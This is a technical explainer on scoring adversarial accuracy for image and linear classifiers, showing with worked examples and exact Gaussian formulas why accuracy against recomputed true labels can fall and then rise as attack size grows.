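# Recomputing true labels after an adversarial perturbation, and why adversarial accuracy can then rise with attack size

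## Adversarial accuracy and the label a perturbed input should carry

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered them to cause mistakes. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Researchers cap the size of the alteration, called a perturbation, because an attacker could otherwise swap one picture for another. They then plot accuracy against the cap to see how quickly the classifier degrades.

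Evaluators usually compare a classifier's output on a perturbed input with the label the input had before the attack. This is clearly right when the change is too small to see, but it may be wrong when the change is large. For example, enough added ink turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a classifier that then outputs "8" is correct, even though the original label would count it as an error. Recomputing the true label for each perturbed input avoids this problem, but the resulting adversarial accuracy can fall and then rise as the allowed perturbation grows, even though a larger limit only gives the attacker more options.

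The true-label function, or oracle, gives the correct class of any input, perturbed or not. It can be a rule, a program, a solver or a group of people. Ma and Ying (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, call it the teacher and separate it from the process that generates the data. Their teacher can label inputs that this process would never produce, which matters because attackers produce such inputs. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, also apply a ground-truth function to the adversarial input itself.

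### Attack size and how an attack searches

A four-pixel image is enough to define the remaining terms. Image A has brightness values 0.70 and 0.55 in its top row and 0.65 and 0.50 in its bottom row, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true-label function returns "bright" if the mean of all four pixels exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The mean is 0.60, so image A is bright. The model learned a shortcut in training and outputs "bright" if the mean of only the two right-hand pixels exceeds 0.5. That mean is 0.525, so the model classifies image A correctly.

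A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack size ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm on either the pixels or the latent variables, which are the few underlying quantities from which a generating process produces an input. The inputs within ε of the original form a ball around it. Lowering every pixel of image A by 0.10 reduces the true mean to 0.50, which makes the image dark. No smaller L∞ change does so. Image A therefore lies 0.10 from the true boundary in the L∞ norm and 0.20 in the L2 norm. This distance is the sample's ease, so an input is easy if it is far from the true boundary and hard if it is near it.

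Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the attack as an optimisation problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a model with parameters θ moves away from label y on input x. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) largest, and the trainer looks for the θ that keeps this worst case small. Nobody can check every point of the ball for a neural network, so attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it climbs fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

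x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sgn(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step length, sgn keeps only the sign of each component, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the ball. The label y keeps its original value however far x(t) moves.

When PGD starts from image A itself, it lowers the two right-hand pixels by the full ε and leaves the left-hand pixels alone, since the model's loss does not depend on them. At ε = 0.10, the right-hand mean drops to 0.425 and the model outputs "dark". The mean of all four pixels is still 0.55, so the image is bright and the model is wrong. At ε = 0.30, the right-hand mean is 0.225 and the model again outputs "dark", but the mean of all four pixels is now 0.45, so the image is dark and the model is correct. This larger perturbation is a label flip, meaning that it changes the class that the true-label function assigns.

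On real networks, PGD can miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, which suggests that better attacks of this kind are hard to find. They concede that isolated worse points may exist. Any measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note about their own measurements in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

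### Why evaluators kept the old label

Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed perturbations so that every perturbed image should look like the original. Salvatore and colleagues use an L∞ attack size of 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. That is about 0.03 on the brightness scale above, which is often too little for people to notice and too little to turn a dog into a truck. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, observe that in most practical robustness work in computer vision, researchers assume that the class stays the same. Their example is a well-known picture of a panda that a network misclassifies after a subtle perturbation, although people still see a panda.

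There was also a practical reason, since test sets have labels for the original inputs but not for the perturbed ones. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this as the reason for not scoring against the class of the perturbed point.

A norm is only a proxy for whether the class has changed. Ma and Ying illustrate this with an optical illusion. One version of the picture looks like a face and another looks like two fishes, at an L2 distance of 43.02 from each other. Adding noise to the face leaves it looking like the same face, but moves it an L2 distance of 89.17. A ball centered on the original face and large enough to hold the noisy one therefore also holds the fishes. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, reproduce digits and photographs whose true class changes after an attacker corrupts 4.5% of the pixels or makes a change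 of L2 size 6.

How far an input can be perturbed before its original label needs checking depends on the data and the type of attack. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) contrasts CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs lie far apart, with the MNIST handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a three into an eight. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe a move away from invisible or content-preserving changes towards inputs that need only look unsuspicious. With such attacks, the original reason for keeping the old label no longer applies, so someone has to check it.

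### Four scoring rules

In this section, f is the model, g is the true-label function, B(x, ε) is the ball of allowed inputs around x, and a(x, ε) is the input in that ball that an attack returns. Pr is the share of original inputs x that satisfy a condition.

- Original-label accuracy: O(ε) = Pr[ f(a(x, ε)) = g(x) ]
- Recomputed-label accuracy: R(ε) = Pr[ f(a(x, ε)) = g(a(x, ε)) ]
- Worst-case agreement: W(ε) = Pr[ f(z) = g(z) for every z in B(x, ε) ]
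- Label-preserving accuracy: P(ε) = Pr[ f(z) = g(x) for every z in B(x, ε) with g(z) = g(x) ]

Original-label accuracy has a second form, which replaces the attack's output by the whole ball:

O\*(ε) = Pr[ f(z) = g(x) for every z in B(x, ε) ]

Both forms are in use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) computes accuracy at the single example that an attack returns and plots it against ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines its curve as the share of inputs still classified correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. The two forms agree if the attack returns a point with f(z) ≠ g(x) whenever the ball contains one.

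For every model, W(ε) is at most P(ε), because if f and g agree on the whole ball, they also agree on the part of it where the class is unchanged. O\*(ε) is also at most P(ε), because a model that keeps the original label on the whole ball keeps it on that part. W(ε) is at most R(ε) for any attack, because agreement on the whole ball includes agreement at the point where the attack stopped. High recomputed-label accuracy is therefore compatible with low worst-case agreement.

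The gap between worst-case agreement and label-preserving accuracy comes from invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that their true class differs but the model's prediction stays the same. For example, an image with 0.90 in both right-hand pixels and 0.20 in both left-hand pixels has a mean of 0.55, so it is bright. Darkening the left-hand pixels by 0.10 each lowers the mean to 0.50, which makes the image dark, but the model uses only the right-hand column and still outputs "bright". The image therefore fails worst-case agreement at ε = 0.10. It passes the label-preserving test because no allowed change can bring the right-hand column below 0.80, so the model always outputs the original label.

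Worst-case agreement and original-label accuracy can also conflict. At ε = 0.10, the ball around image A contains a dark image. The model would have to output "bright" on that image to be correct under the original label, but "dark" to match the true label. No model can meet both requirements for any input whose ball crosses the true boundary. A perfect model, with f = g everywhere, has worst-case agreement of 100% at every attack size, while its O\*(ε) falls to the share of inputs whose ball lies wholly inside their own class.

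### The same rules in the literature

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. (It also warns that the probability in such a definition may not exist on some abstract spaces. The probability does exist on Euclidean space when the decision regions are measurable.) Much of the difference between definitions lies in what they compare the model's output with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions this way, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study two of the same definitions under other names. Each risk is the share of inputs for which some z in the ball meets the condition in the left-hand column.

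| Condition for failure | Names of the risk | One minus the risk |
|---|---|---|
| f(z) ≠ f(x) | prediction change | none of the four scores |
| f(z) ≠ g(x) | corrupted instance; constant in the ball | original-label accuracy under a perfect attacker |
| f(z) ≠ g(z) | error region; exact in the ball | worst-case agreement |

Prediction change involves no true label at all, so a model that outputs the same wrong class everywhere has no risk under it.

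Gourdeau and colleagues show that a correct model can have zero accuracy under the constant-in-the-ball definition. Their example is a parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether a chosen subset of them has an odd or an even sum. Flipping any bit of the subset changes the true class, so an attacker who may flip one bit can make every prediction of the true function count as wrong against the original label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* adds that a function that always outputs the same class gets 50% on uniformly random strings. The thesis makes a similar comparison for conjunctions, where the true class is 1 only if k chosen bits are all 1. With k = 3 and one flip allowed, the true function has a risk of (k + 1)/2^k, or one half, while always answering 0 has a risk of one eighth. When the ball grows to cover the whole space, a constant function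 minimizes the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true function minimizes the exact-in-the-ball risk.

Scoring against the old label can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose the true conjunction has 4 variables and the model has learned one with 20. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker facing uniformly random strings needs about 10 flips on average to change the model's output, but never more than 5 to reach a string on which the model and the truth disagree. Because the model outputs 0 on almost every string, the attacker only has to make the true conjunction equal 1. The resulting strings are again invariance-based examples, which scoring against the old label misses.

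Both groups prefer the comparison with g(z), and they are right in principle, because a mistake is a disagreement with the truth about the input that the model received. But worst-case agreement is a hard target to meet. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, any classifier with a 1% error rate drops to a worst-case agreement of one half once the attacker may change about 117 bits. Worst-case agreement is also hard to compute. If the set of inputs is finite, an evaluator with access to the oracle can in principle check every point of the ball. For real-valued inputs, Gourdeau and colleagues note that it is unclear how to evaluate either definition exactly, since the ball contains infinitely many points. Recomputed-label accuracy is appealing mainly because it needs only one oracle query per attacked input.

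Suggala and colleagues have also published a form of label-preserving accuracy. They object that the usual definition counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label, even when the perturbation has changed the true label. They let the attacker choose only perturbations with g(x + δ) = g(x), and they subtract the errors the model makes without an attack. Their adversarial risk plus the ordinary error rate therefore equals 1 − P(ε). They prove that, under this definition, an ideal classifier is both accurate and robust, so the supposed trade-off between the two disappears. Vilucchio and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to consistent attacks, which must leave the true score unchanged as well as the true class.

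All of these differences vanish if no input lies within ε of the true boundary. Then g(z) = g(x) throughout every ball, and the conditions behind O\*, W and P coincide. Suggala and colleagues call this assumption about the inputs a margin condition, and Diochnos and colleagues call it "truth proximity". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, still rely on it to treat the three risks in the table as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. If the assumption fails for some inputs, the differences can be no larger than the share of those inputs. For example, if 3% of a test set lies within ε of the true boundary, no two of O\*, W and P can differ by more than three percentage points.

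### Which scores can rise with attack size

When attack size ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every perturbation allowed at ε₁ is also allowed at ε₂, so B(x, ε₁) lies inside B(x, ε₂). If an input passes the test for O\* at ε₂, the model gives the original label at every point of the larger ball. It therefore gives that label at every point of the smaller ball, and the input also passes at ε₁. The inputs that pass at ε₂ are a subset of those that pass at ε₁, so O\*(ε₂) ≤ O\*(ε₁).

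The same argument covers worst-case agreement, with f(z) = g(z) in place of f(z) = g(x). It also covers label-preserving accuracy, where the attacker may use only the part of the ball where g(z) = g(x). That condition does not involve ε, so the permitted part of the smaller ball lies inside the permitted part of the larger one. All three scores can therefore stay level or fall as ε grows, but cannot rise.

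*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this fact to test attacks. If an attack succeeds less often when it is allowed to distort the input more, it is probably flawed. The test is sound when predictions are scored against the original label.

For recomputed-label accuracy the proof breaks at its first step. The score depends on one point per input, a(x, ε), and the point for ε₁ need not have any bearing on the point for ε₂. Image A already supplies a counterexample, since the model is wrong about the attacked image at ε = 0.10 and right about it at ε = 0.30. Add an image B with all four pixels at 0.95, which stays bright for both model and truth at these attack sizes, and the scores on the two-image test set under the PGD attack described above are these:

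| Score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-label accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-case agreement | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Label-preserving accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Recomputed-label accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy among images whose class survived | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The model is no more robust at ε = 0.30 than at 0.10. The image that fooled it at 0.10 is still within the attacker's reach at 0.30, but PGD has moved past it. When many inputs lie at different distances from the boundary, this happens at a different ε for each, so accuracy can dip and recover smoothly as ε grows. Two linear classifiers are enough to produce this pattern.

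PGD goes past the damaging image because it maximises the loss against the original label, while the score uses the recomputed one. A darker image A always gives a higher loss against the original label, whether or not the true class has changed. If an attack instead searched for points with f(z) ≠ g(z), and always found one if it existed, recomputed-label accuracy would measure worst-case agreement between f and g, and the curve could no longer rise with attack size. Such an attack has to evaluate g during its search, which takes little computation if g is a formula but many human judgements if g is a group of people.

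Recomputed-label accuracy also depends on the attack as well as the model, so a figure for it means little unless the attack is reported too. For example, two attackers might perturb image A with ε = 0.30. The first stops as soon as the model's output changes, after lowering the right-hand pixels by 0.025, and the second uses the whole allowance. Both succeed by the original label, because both make the model output something other than "bright". By the recomputed label, the model is wrong against the first attacker but right against the second.

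The last row of the table comes from a repair that looks safer. The evaluator discards every attacked input whose true class has changed and computes accuracy on the remainder:

Pr[ f(a(x, ε)) = g(x), among those x with g(a(x, ε)) = g(x) ]

Every input that remains in the group has a correct label, so each is scored fairly, but the group changes with ε. At ε = 0.10 both images remain and the model gets one of them right. At ε = 0.30 image A drops out, leaving only image B, and accuracy rises to 100% even though the model's output on each image has not changed. Hard inputs tend to drop out first because they are nearest to the true boundary, and they are often the ones the model gets wrong. Label-preserving accuracy avoids this problem by keeping every input in the denominator and restricting the attacker's choices instead.

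Ma and Ying build a similar selection into one of their definitions. Their teacher may answer "uncertain", and they require the model to match the teacher with high probability among the attacked inputs on which the teacher is certain. This requirement applies to the worst case over a family of attacked distributions. If the family contains every distribution supported within a distance δ of the data, increasing δ only adds distributions, so the worst case cannot improve. If the family contains only the output of one attack, such as a single gradient step of length δ, changing δ replaces that distribution and can change which inputs are uncertain, so the score can rise.

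## Why accuracy can fall and then rise: two linear classifiers worked in numbers

Inputs in a large population lie at many different distances from the true boundary, so the jump seen with image A becomes a smooth curve. For two linear classifiers, that curve has an exact formula. The calculation and its figures are original, not from a published experiment, and readers can check them using the formulas below.

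### Two boundaries and one step

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, and assigns the class by the sign of the score. The true-label function is a linear classifier with weights w\* and score a, and the model is another with weights w and score b. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the absolute value of each score is the L2 distance from the input to that classifier's boundary.

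Each coordinate of an input is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Both scores then follow the same distribution, and their correlation is m, the cosine of the angle between w\* and w. With m = 0.95, the angle is about 18 degrees. Vilucchio and colleagues use the same setting up to a change of scale, and they also treat the two scores as a correlated Gaussian pair that gives the signed distances to the two boundaries.

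We consider only inputs of the positive class, for which a > 0, but by symmetry the results also hold for the negative class. The attacker can lower b the most within an L2 budget of ε by taking a step of length ε directly against w. PGD with an L2 budget moves in the same direction, because the gradient of a linear model's loss always lies along w. The step reduces b to b − ε but a only to a − mε, because w and w\* are not quite parallel.

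These expressions don't contain the number of coordinates, but that number affects how large the attack looks relative to the input. An input with 10,000 coordinates has a typical length of about 100, so a step of length 2 is only about 2% of that. As shown below, this step still changes the true class of most inputs.

### Each input is wrong over one range of attack sizes

The model's prediction changes when ε passes b, and the true class changes when ε passes a/m. The model is wrong only when ε is between those two values.

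For an input with a = 0.80 and b = 0.50, the model's answer changes at ε = 0.50 and the true class changes at ε = 0.84, so the model is wrong between 0.50 and 0.84 and right at every larger ε. For an input with the same a but b = 0.90, the true class changes first, at 0.84, and the model's answer changes at 0.90. Between those values, the perturbed input is an invariance-based adversarial example. If b is negative, the model is wrong before any attack and stays wrong until ε reaches a/m.

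The length of this range depends on how well the two boundaries line up. For a given b, the true score is normal with mean mb and variance 1 − m², one of the standard facts that Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, collects. It follows that

a = mb + sz, with s = √(1 − m²) ≈ 0.312,

where z is a standard normal variable independent of b. Dividing by m shows that a/m − b = (s/m)z ≈ 0.329z. The range of error therefore runs between b and b + 0.329z. Among inputs that the model initially gets right, its average length is about 0.25.

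Recomputed-label accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose range does not contain ε. At ε = 0, this excludes only the 10.1% of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. As ε increases, more ranges begin than end at first, so accuracy falls. By ε = 2, most of the ranges have ended.

### The score as a Gaussian integral

An attacked positive input counts as correct in two cases. Either both scores are still positive, or both have become negative:

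R(ε) = 2 · Pr[ a > mε, b > ε ] + 2 · Pr[ 0 < a < mε, b < ε ]

The factor 2 is there because only half of all inputs are positive. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ(t) the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and k = m/s ≈ 3.04. Substituting a = mb + sz and integrating over the value t of b gives

R(ε) = 2 ∫\_{ε}^{∞} φ(t) Φ(k(t − ε)) dt + 2 ∫\_{−∞}^{ε} φ(t) [ Φ(k(ε − t)) − Φ(−kt) ] dt

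At ε = 0 this reduces to 1/2 + arcsin(m)/π, or 89.9%. The quadrant probability behind that expression is old, and Meyer traces it to Stieltjes in 1889. For other values of ε, the integral can be written with Owen's T function. T(h, c) is the probability that two independent standard normal variables X and Y satisfy X > h and 0 < Y < cX, for positive h and c. Komelj (2023), in *The Bivariate Normal Integral via Owen's T Function*, gives the joint probability of two correlated normal variables in terms of T, with series for computing it. Here the result is

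R(ε) = 1 + Φ(−ε) − 4T(mε, s/m) − 2T(ε, m/s)

The other three scores have similar formulas. Original-label accuracy is the share of positive inputs with b > ε, which is Φ(−ε) + 2T(ε, m/s). Since no perturbation of size ε lowers b more than the straight step does, this share also equals O\*(ε).

An input has worst-case agreement if it lies at least ε from both boundaries and the model classifies it correctly before the perturbation. The share of such inputs is 2Φ(−ε) − 4T(ε, √((1 − m)/(1 + m))).

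For label-preserving accuracy, the attacker has to reach a point where b is negative and a is still positive. If z > 0, the straight step gets there with a perturbation of size b. If z < 0, the straight step changes the true class first, so the attacker has to go to where the two boundaries meet, which takes a perturbation of size √(b² + z²). Adding the two cases gives an accuracy of Φ(−ε) + (arcsin(m)/π) · exp(−ε²/2).

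| Score for the same model | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed-label accuracy, full step | 89.9% | 82.6% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Label-preserving accuracy | 89.9% | 66.1% | 40.1% | 7.7% |
| Original-label accuracy | 89.9% | 61.1% | 31.7% | 4.6% |
| Worst-case agreement | 89.9% | 52.8% | 25.6% | 3.2% |

At ε = 2 the same model has a recomputed-label accuracy of 96.9% and a worst-case agreement of 3.2%. Only the second figure measures robustness. A reader who mistook the first for robustness would conclude that attacking this model improves it.

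### Why the curve has to turn

The slope of the curve separates the two effects:

R′(ε) = 4m φ(mε) [ Φ(sε) − 1/2 ] − 2φ(ε) Φ(−kε)

The first term comes from inputs whose true class changes at ε. The model goes from right to wrong on some of them, because it still gives the old class, but from wrong to right on more of them, because it had already switched to the new one. The net effect is to raise accuracy at every ε above zero. The second term comes from inputs on which the model's answer changes at ε, and its net effect is always to lower accuracy.

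At ε = 0 the first term is zero and the second is −0.40 for any m below 1, so the curve always falls at first. When m is positive, R(ε) approaches 100% for large ε, so it must rise later. With m = 0.95 the two terms cancel at ε ≈ 0.42, where accuracy reaches its minimum of 82.4%. Beyond ε ≈ 1.2, accuracy is higher under attack than without one.

A worse model's accuracy falls further and recovers at a larger ε. With m = 0.5, recomputed-label accuracy is 67% at ε = 0, 52% at ε = 1 and 69% at ε = 2. So a rise in accuracy doesn't show that a model is good.

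### Label flips and sample ease

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that a neural network's adversarial accuracy fell and then rose as attacks grew. They explained that larger attacks change more of the true labels but also make the attacked examples easier to classify. Both effects can be computed exactly in the linear case. The share of inputs whose true class has changed is 2Φ(mε) − 1, and an input's distance from the true boundary after the attack is |a − mε|.

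| After the full step | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs whose true class has changed | 0% | 36.5% | 65.8% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy on those inputs | – | 79.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on the other inputs | 89.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% | 62.4% |
| Average distance from the true boundary | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| Inputs within 0.25 of the true boundary | 19.7% | 35.4% | 25.4% | 6.7% |

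At ε = 0.5 the attack has pushed many inputs up to the true boundary, and more than a third now lie within 0.25 of it, almost twice the share in natural data. At ε = 1 the average distance has hardly changed, but most inputs have crossed the boundary. At ε = 2 the average input lies deeper inside its new class than natural inputs lie inside theirs, so the attacked test set is easier than the original one.

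Here, an input becomes easier to classify only if its label also flips. The attack always moves a positive input towards the negative side, so the input must cross the boundary to end up further from it than it started. A label flip alone doesn't ensure high accuracy, because inputs that have only just crossed are still hard to classify. Accuracy on the changed inputs is therefore 79.4% at ε = 0.5 but 99.0% at ε = 2.

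Accuracy depends mostly on distance from the true boundary, but also on whether the attack has changed the true class. The model classifies a natural input at distance d from the boundary correctly with probability Φ(kd). For an attacked input at the same distance, the probability is Φ(kd + sε) if the true class has changed and Φ(kd − sε) if it has not. At d = 0.25 and ε = 2, accuracy is 78% for natural inputs, 92% for changed inputs and 55% for unchanged ones. The attack lowers the model's score slightly more than it lowers the true score, so the model is more likely to predict "negative" than it would be on a natural input with the same true score. This raises accuracy on inputs that have become negative and lowers it on those that have not.

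Discarding every input whose class has changed is also unreliable. In the two-image example, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose from 50% to 100%. Here it falls from 89.9% to 62.4%, because an input that keeps its class after a long step towards the boundary usually ends up just short of it. An evaluator who discards changed inputs may see accuracy rise or fall, depending on how the inputs were spread out before the attack.

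### How the stopping rule decides the shape

All the figures so far are for an attacker who uses the whole budget on every input, but many attacks do not. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) distinguishes bounded attacks such as PGD, whose perturbation size is the same for every image, from attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image.

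Suppose the attacker moves along the same line but stops as soon as the model's answer differs from the original class. An input the model already gets wrong does not move. Any other input with b < ε stops at the model's boundary, where its true score is a − mb = sz. If z is positive, the true class has not changed, and the model's answer remains wrong at every larger ε. If z is negative, the true class changed before the model's answer did, and the answer remains correct.

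So when ε is very large, the 10.1% of inputs that the model got wrong at the start are still wrong. Another 50% have positive z and are now wrong too. The remaining 39.9%, or arcsin(m)/π, are right.

| Recomputed-label accuracy by attack rule | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step on every input | 89.9% | 82.6% | 87.3% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Full step, skipping inputs already misclassified | 89.9% | 73.2% | 77.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
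| Stop when the answer changes | 89.9% | 63.2% | 50.7% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Same, but undo the step if the answer never changes | 89.9% | 70.7% | 55.8% | 42.2% | 39.9% |

Attack code often both skips inputs that the model already gets wrong and stops early, and the second row separates the two. Skipping those inputs lowers the curve, but the curve still dips and recovers. Stopping early removes the rise. Under the full step, an input whose model answer has changed keeps moving until its true class changes too, which turns an error into a correct answer. Early stopping prevents this in every case.

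Total accuracy cannot rise under the stopping rule, although many inputs still recover. These inputs become errors when their true class changes, then become correct again when the model's answer changes. At any ε, half of the inputs whose model score equals ε have positive z and become permanent errors, while fewer than half recover. Inputs whose true class changes before the model's answer add further losses. The slope is −2φ(ε)Φ(−kε) − 2mφ(mε)Φ(−sε), and both terms are negative.

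Original-label accuracy shows none of this. For a linear model, once b − ε falls below zero it stays there as ε grows, so the full step and the early stop both give 4.6% at ε = 2. With recomputed labels, the full step gives 96.9% and the early stop 41.2%. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every original-label figure and still publish recomputed-label curves of opposite shape.

In nonlinear networks, overshooting can make a network look more robust than it is even when no label flips. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) found that an image misclassified at one step of an attack can be classified correctly again after more perturbation. On one of its residual networks, accuracy measured at the current step was not monotonic and settled well above "cumulative" accuracy, which by definition cannot rise. Attacks with a fixed number of steps were also significantly weaker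 than attacks that stopped on success. An evaluator who sees accuracy rise therefore has to find out whether label flips or this other kind of overshooting caused it.

### When the rise disappears

Accuracy can rise with attack size only if the attacker ignores the recomputed label. If the attacker searched fully for points where the classifier's output differs from that label, accuracy would equal worst-case agreement, which falls from 89.9% to 3.2% in this example.

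The evaluator can approximate worst-case agreement with much less computation by keeping the ordinary full-step attack but querying the true-label function at every point along the way. An input then counts as correct only if the model is right at all of those points. An input passes this test if a > mε and b > ε, and the share that pass is 53.6% at ε = 0.5, 26.6% at ε = 1 and 3.6% at ε = 2. These figures are within about one percentage point of worst-case agreement because the path of every input crosses a region where the model is wrong. The steps have to be short, since about a quarter of the initially correct inputs have a range of error shorter than 0.1, and an attack with steps of that length can jump over some of these ranges.

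The rise also depends on the model classifying inputs correctly far inside the other class. A linear model always does, because its boundary passes through the origin at a small angle to the true one, so the region where the two disagree becomes a small part of the space that attacked inputs reach. Suppose instead that the model reverses its answer whenever its score is above 2 or below −2. This affects only 4.6% of natural inputs, and accuracy without an attack is still 85%. Under the same full step, recomputed-label accuracy is 81% at ε = 0.5, 87% at both ε = 1 and ε = 2, and 31% at ε = 3. As ε grows further, accuracy approaches zero because nearly every attacked input lands in the region where the answer is reversed, even though few natural inputs do.

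Attacked inputs may also fall outside the data distribution. The true-label function in this example assigns a class to every point, but a person shown a badly distorted photograph may not see either class in it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) allows for this with a ground-truth classifier that outputs one of the two real classes or a "nonrelevant" class, which natural data never has. Its definition of an adversarial example requires the original and perturbed inputs to share a real class, so nonrelevant points don't count as adversarial examples.

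Recomputed-label accuracy has no such exclusion built in, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat nonrelevant inputs. Suppose that inputs count as nonrelevant when their true score is above 3 or below −3, as it is for only 0.3% of natural inputs. At ε = 2 this changes almost nothing, but at ε = 4 the full step carries 57.6% of inputs past −3. If the evaluator counts those as errors, because the model can only answer "positive" or "negative", accuracy drops to 42.4%, and the curve falls, rises and falls again as ε grows. If the evaluator discards them, accuracy is close to 100%. The model and the attack are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the evaluator treats inputs that have no class.

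Accuracy cannot rise if the attack leaves every true class unchanged, because each recomputed label then equals the original. With m = 0, for example, a step against w does not change the true score, and recomputed-label accuracy is Φ(−ε), which falls from 50% towards zero as ε grows. For other values of m, an attacker can avoid changing the true label by moving only in directions that keep the true score fixed, as the consistent attacks of Vilucchio and colleagues do.

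## Attacks that must leave the true score unchanged: exact results for linear models

An attacker who may not change the true score cannot change the true class, so the original label stays correct however large the attack becomes. A fixed score also fixes the sample ease, so neither cause of the fall and later rise in adversarial accuracy remains. Vilucchio and colleagues (ICML 2026) calculate exactly how much damage such an attacker can do to a linear classifier.

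### The definition and three errors

Write ⟨w, x⟩ for the model's score on input x and ⟨w\*, x⟩ for the true score. A higher true score means a higher probability of the positive class. In the noiseless case, this probability jumps from 0 to 1 as the score passes zero. A perturbation δ of size at most ε is a consistent attack if it meets two conditions:

- The model's answer on x + δ differs from its answer on x.
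- The true score stays the same, so ⟨w\*, x + δ⟩ = ⟨w\*, x⟩.

With noisy labels, the second condition rules out more than a change of class. A perturbation might lower the probability of the positive class from 0.99 to 0.51. Positive is still the more likely class, but the label is now almost a coin toss, so an error there is weak evidence about the model. The paper's first version, from 2025, required only that this probability stay the same. In the noiseless case, that would allow any move within a class, but the formulas cover only moves that keep the score fixed, which the final version requires.

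Vilucchio and colleagues then define three errors, in which y is the label of the original input:

- Robust error, E_rob(ε), is the share of inputs for which some perturbation of size up to ε makes the model's answer differ from y. It equals 1 − O\*(ε).
- Consistent robust error, E_cns(ε), is the same share when the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged.
- Consistent boundary error, E_bnd(ε), counts only the inputs that the model gets right before the attack and wrong after one of these restricted perturbations.

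The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so every input that the model already gets wrong counts towards E_cns. Consistent robust error is therefore the ordinary error rate plus the consistent boundary error. As shown below, these two measures can move in opposite directions when the model changes.

### When a consistent attack exists

For an L2 budget, the condition follows in four steps.

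1. A perturbation δ changes the true score by ⟨w\*, δ⟩. This has to be zero, so δ must be orthogonal to w\*, meaning at a right angle to it.
2. Split w into a part along w\* and a part w⊥ orthogonal to w\*. The first part contributes nothing to ⟨w, δ⟩, so the model's score changes by ⟨w⊥, δ⟩.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ε‖w⊥‖ in absolute value, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. The attacker reaches the maximum by taking a step of length ε along w⊥, in whichever direction moves the model's score towards zero.
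4. Changing the model's answer takes a change of at least |⟨w, x⟩|.

Apart from ties at exactly zero, a consistent attack therefore exists if and only if

ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |⟨w, x⟩|.

Dividing both sides by ‖w‖ shows that the vulnerable inputs are those within ρε of the model's boundary, where ρ = ‖w⊥‖/‖w‖ is the sine of the angle between the two weight vectors. An unrestricted attacker can change the model's answer on every input within ε of that boundary. If the model's weights point in the same direction as the true weights, ρ is zero and no consistent attack exists at any size.

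Vilucchio and colleagues also treat other norms, for which ρ depends on how the weights line up with the coordinate axes. For example, with two coordinates, an L∞ budget and a correlation of m = 0.95 between the two scores, ρ is 0.25 if the true weights are (1, 0), because the consistent attacker can change only the second coordinate. If the true weights weight both coordinates equally, ρ is 0.33, because the attacker can raise one by ε and lower the other by ε. The angle between model and truth is the same in both cases. A value of ρ therefore applies only to the norm it was calculated for.

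### The restricted attack as a smaller ordinary attack

Let y be +1 or −1. The product y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the model is right, and the attacker wants to make it negative. The best ordinary attack lowers it by ε‖w‖, and the best consistent attack lowers it by ε‖w⊥‖, which is ρε‖w‖. The two attacks therefore differ only in their effective size:

E_cns(ε) = E_rob(ρε).

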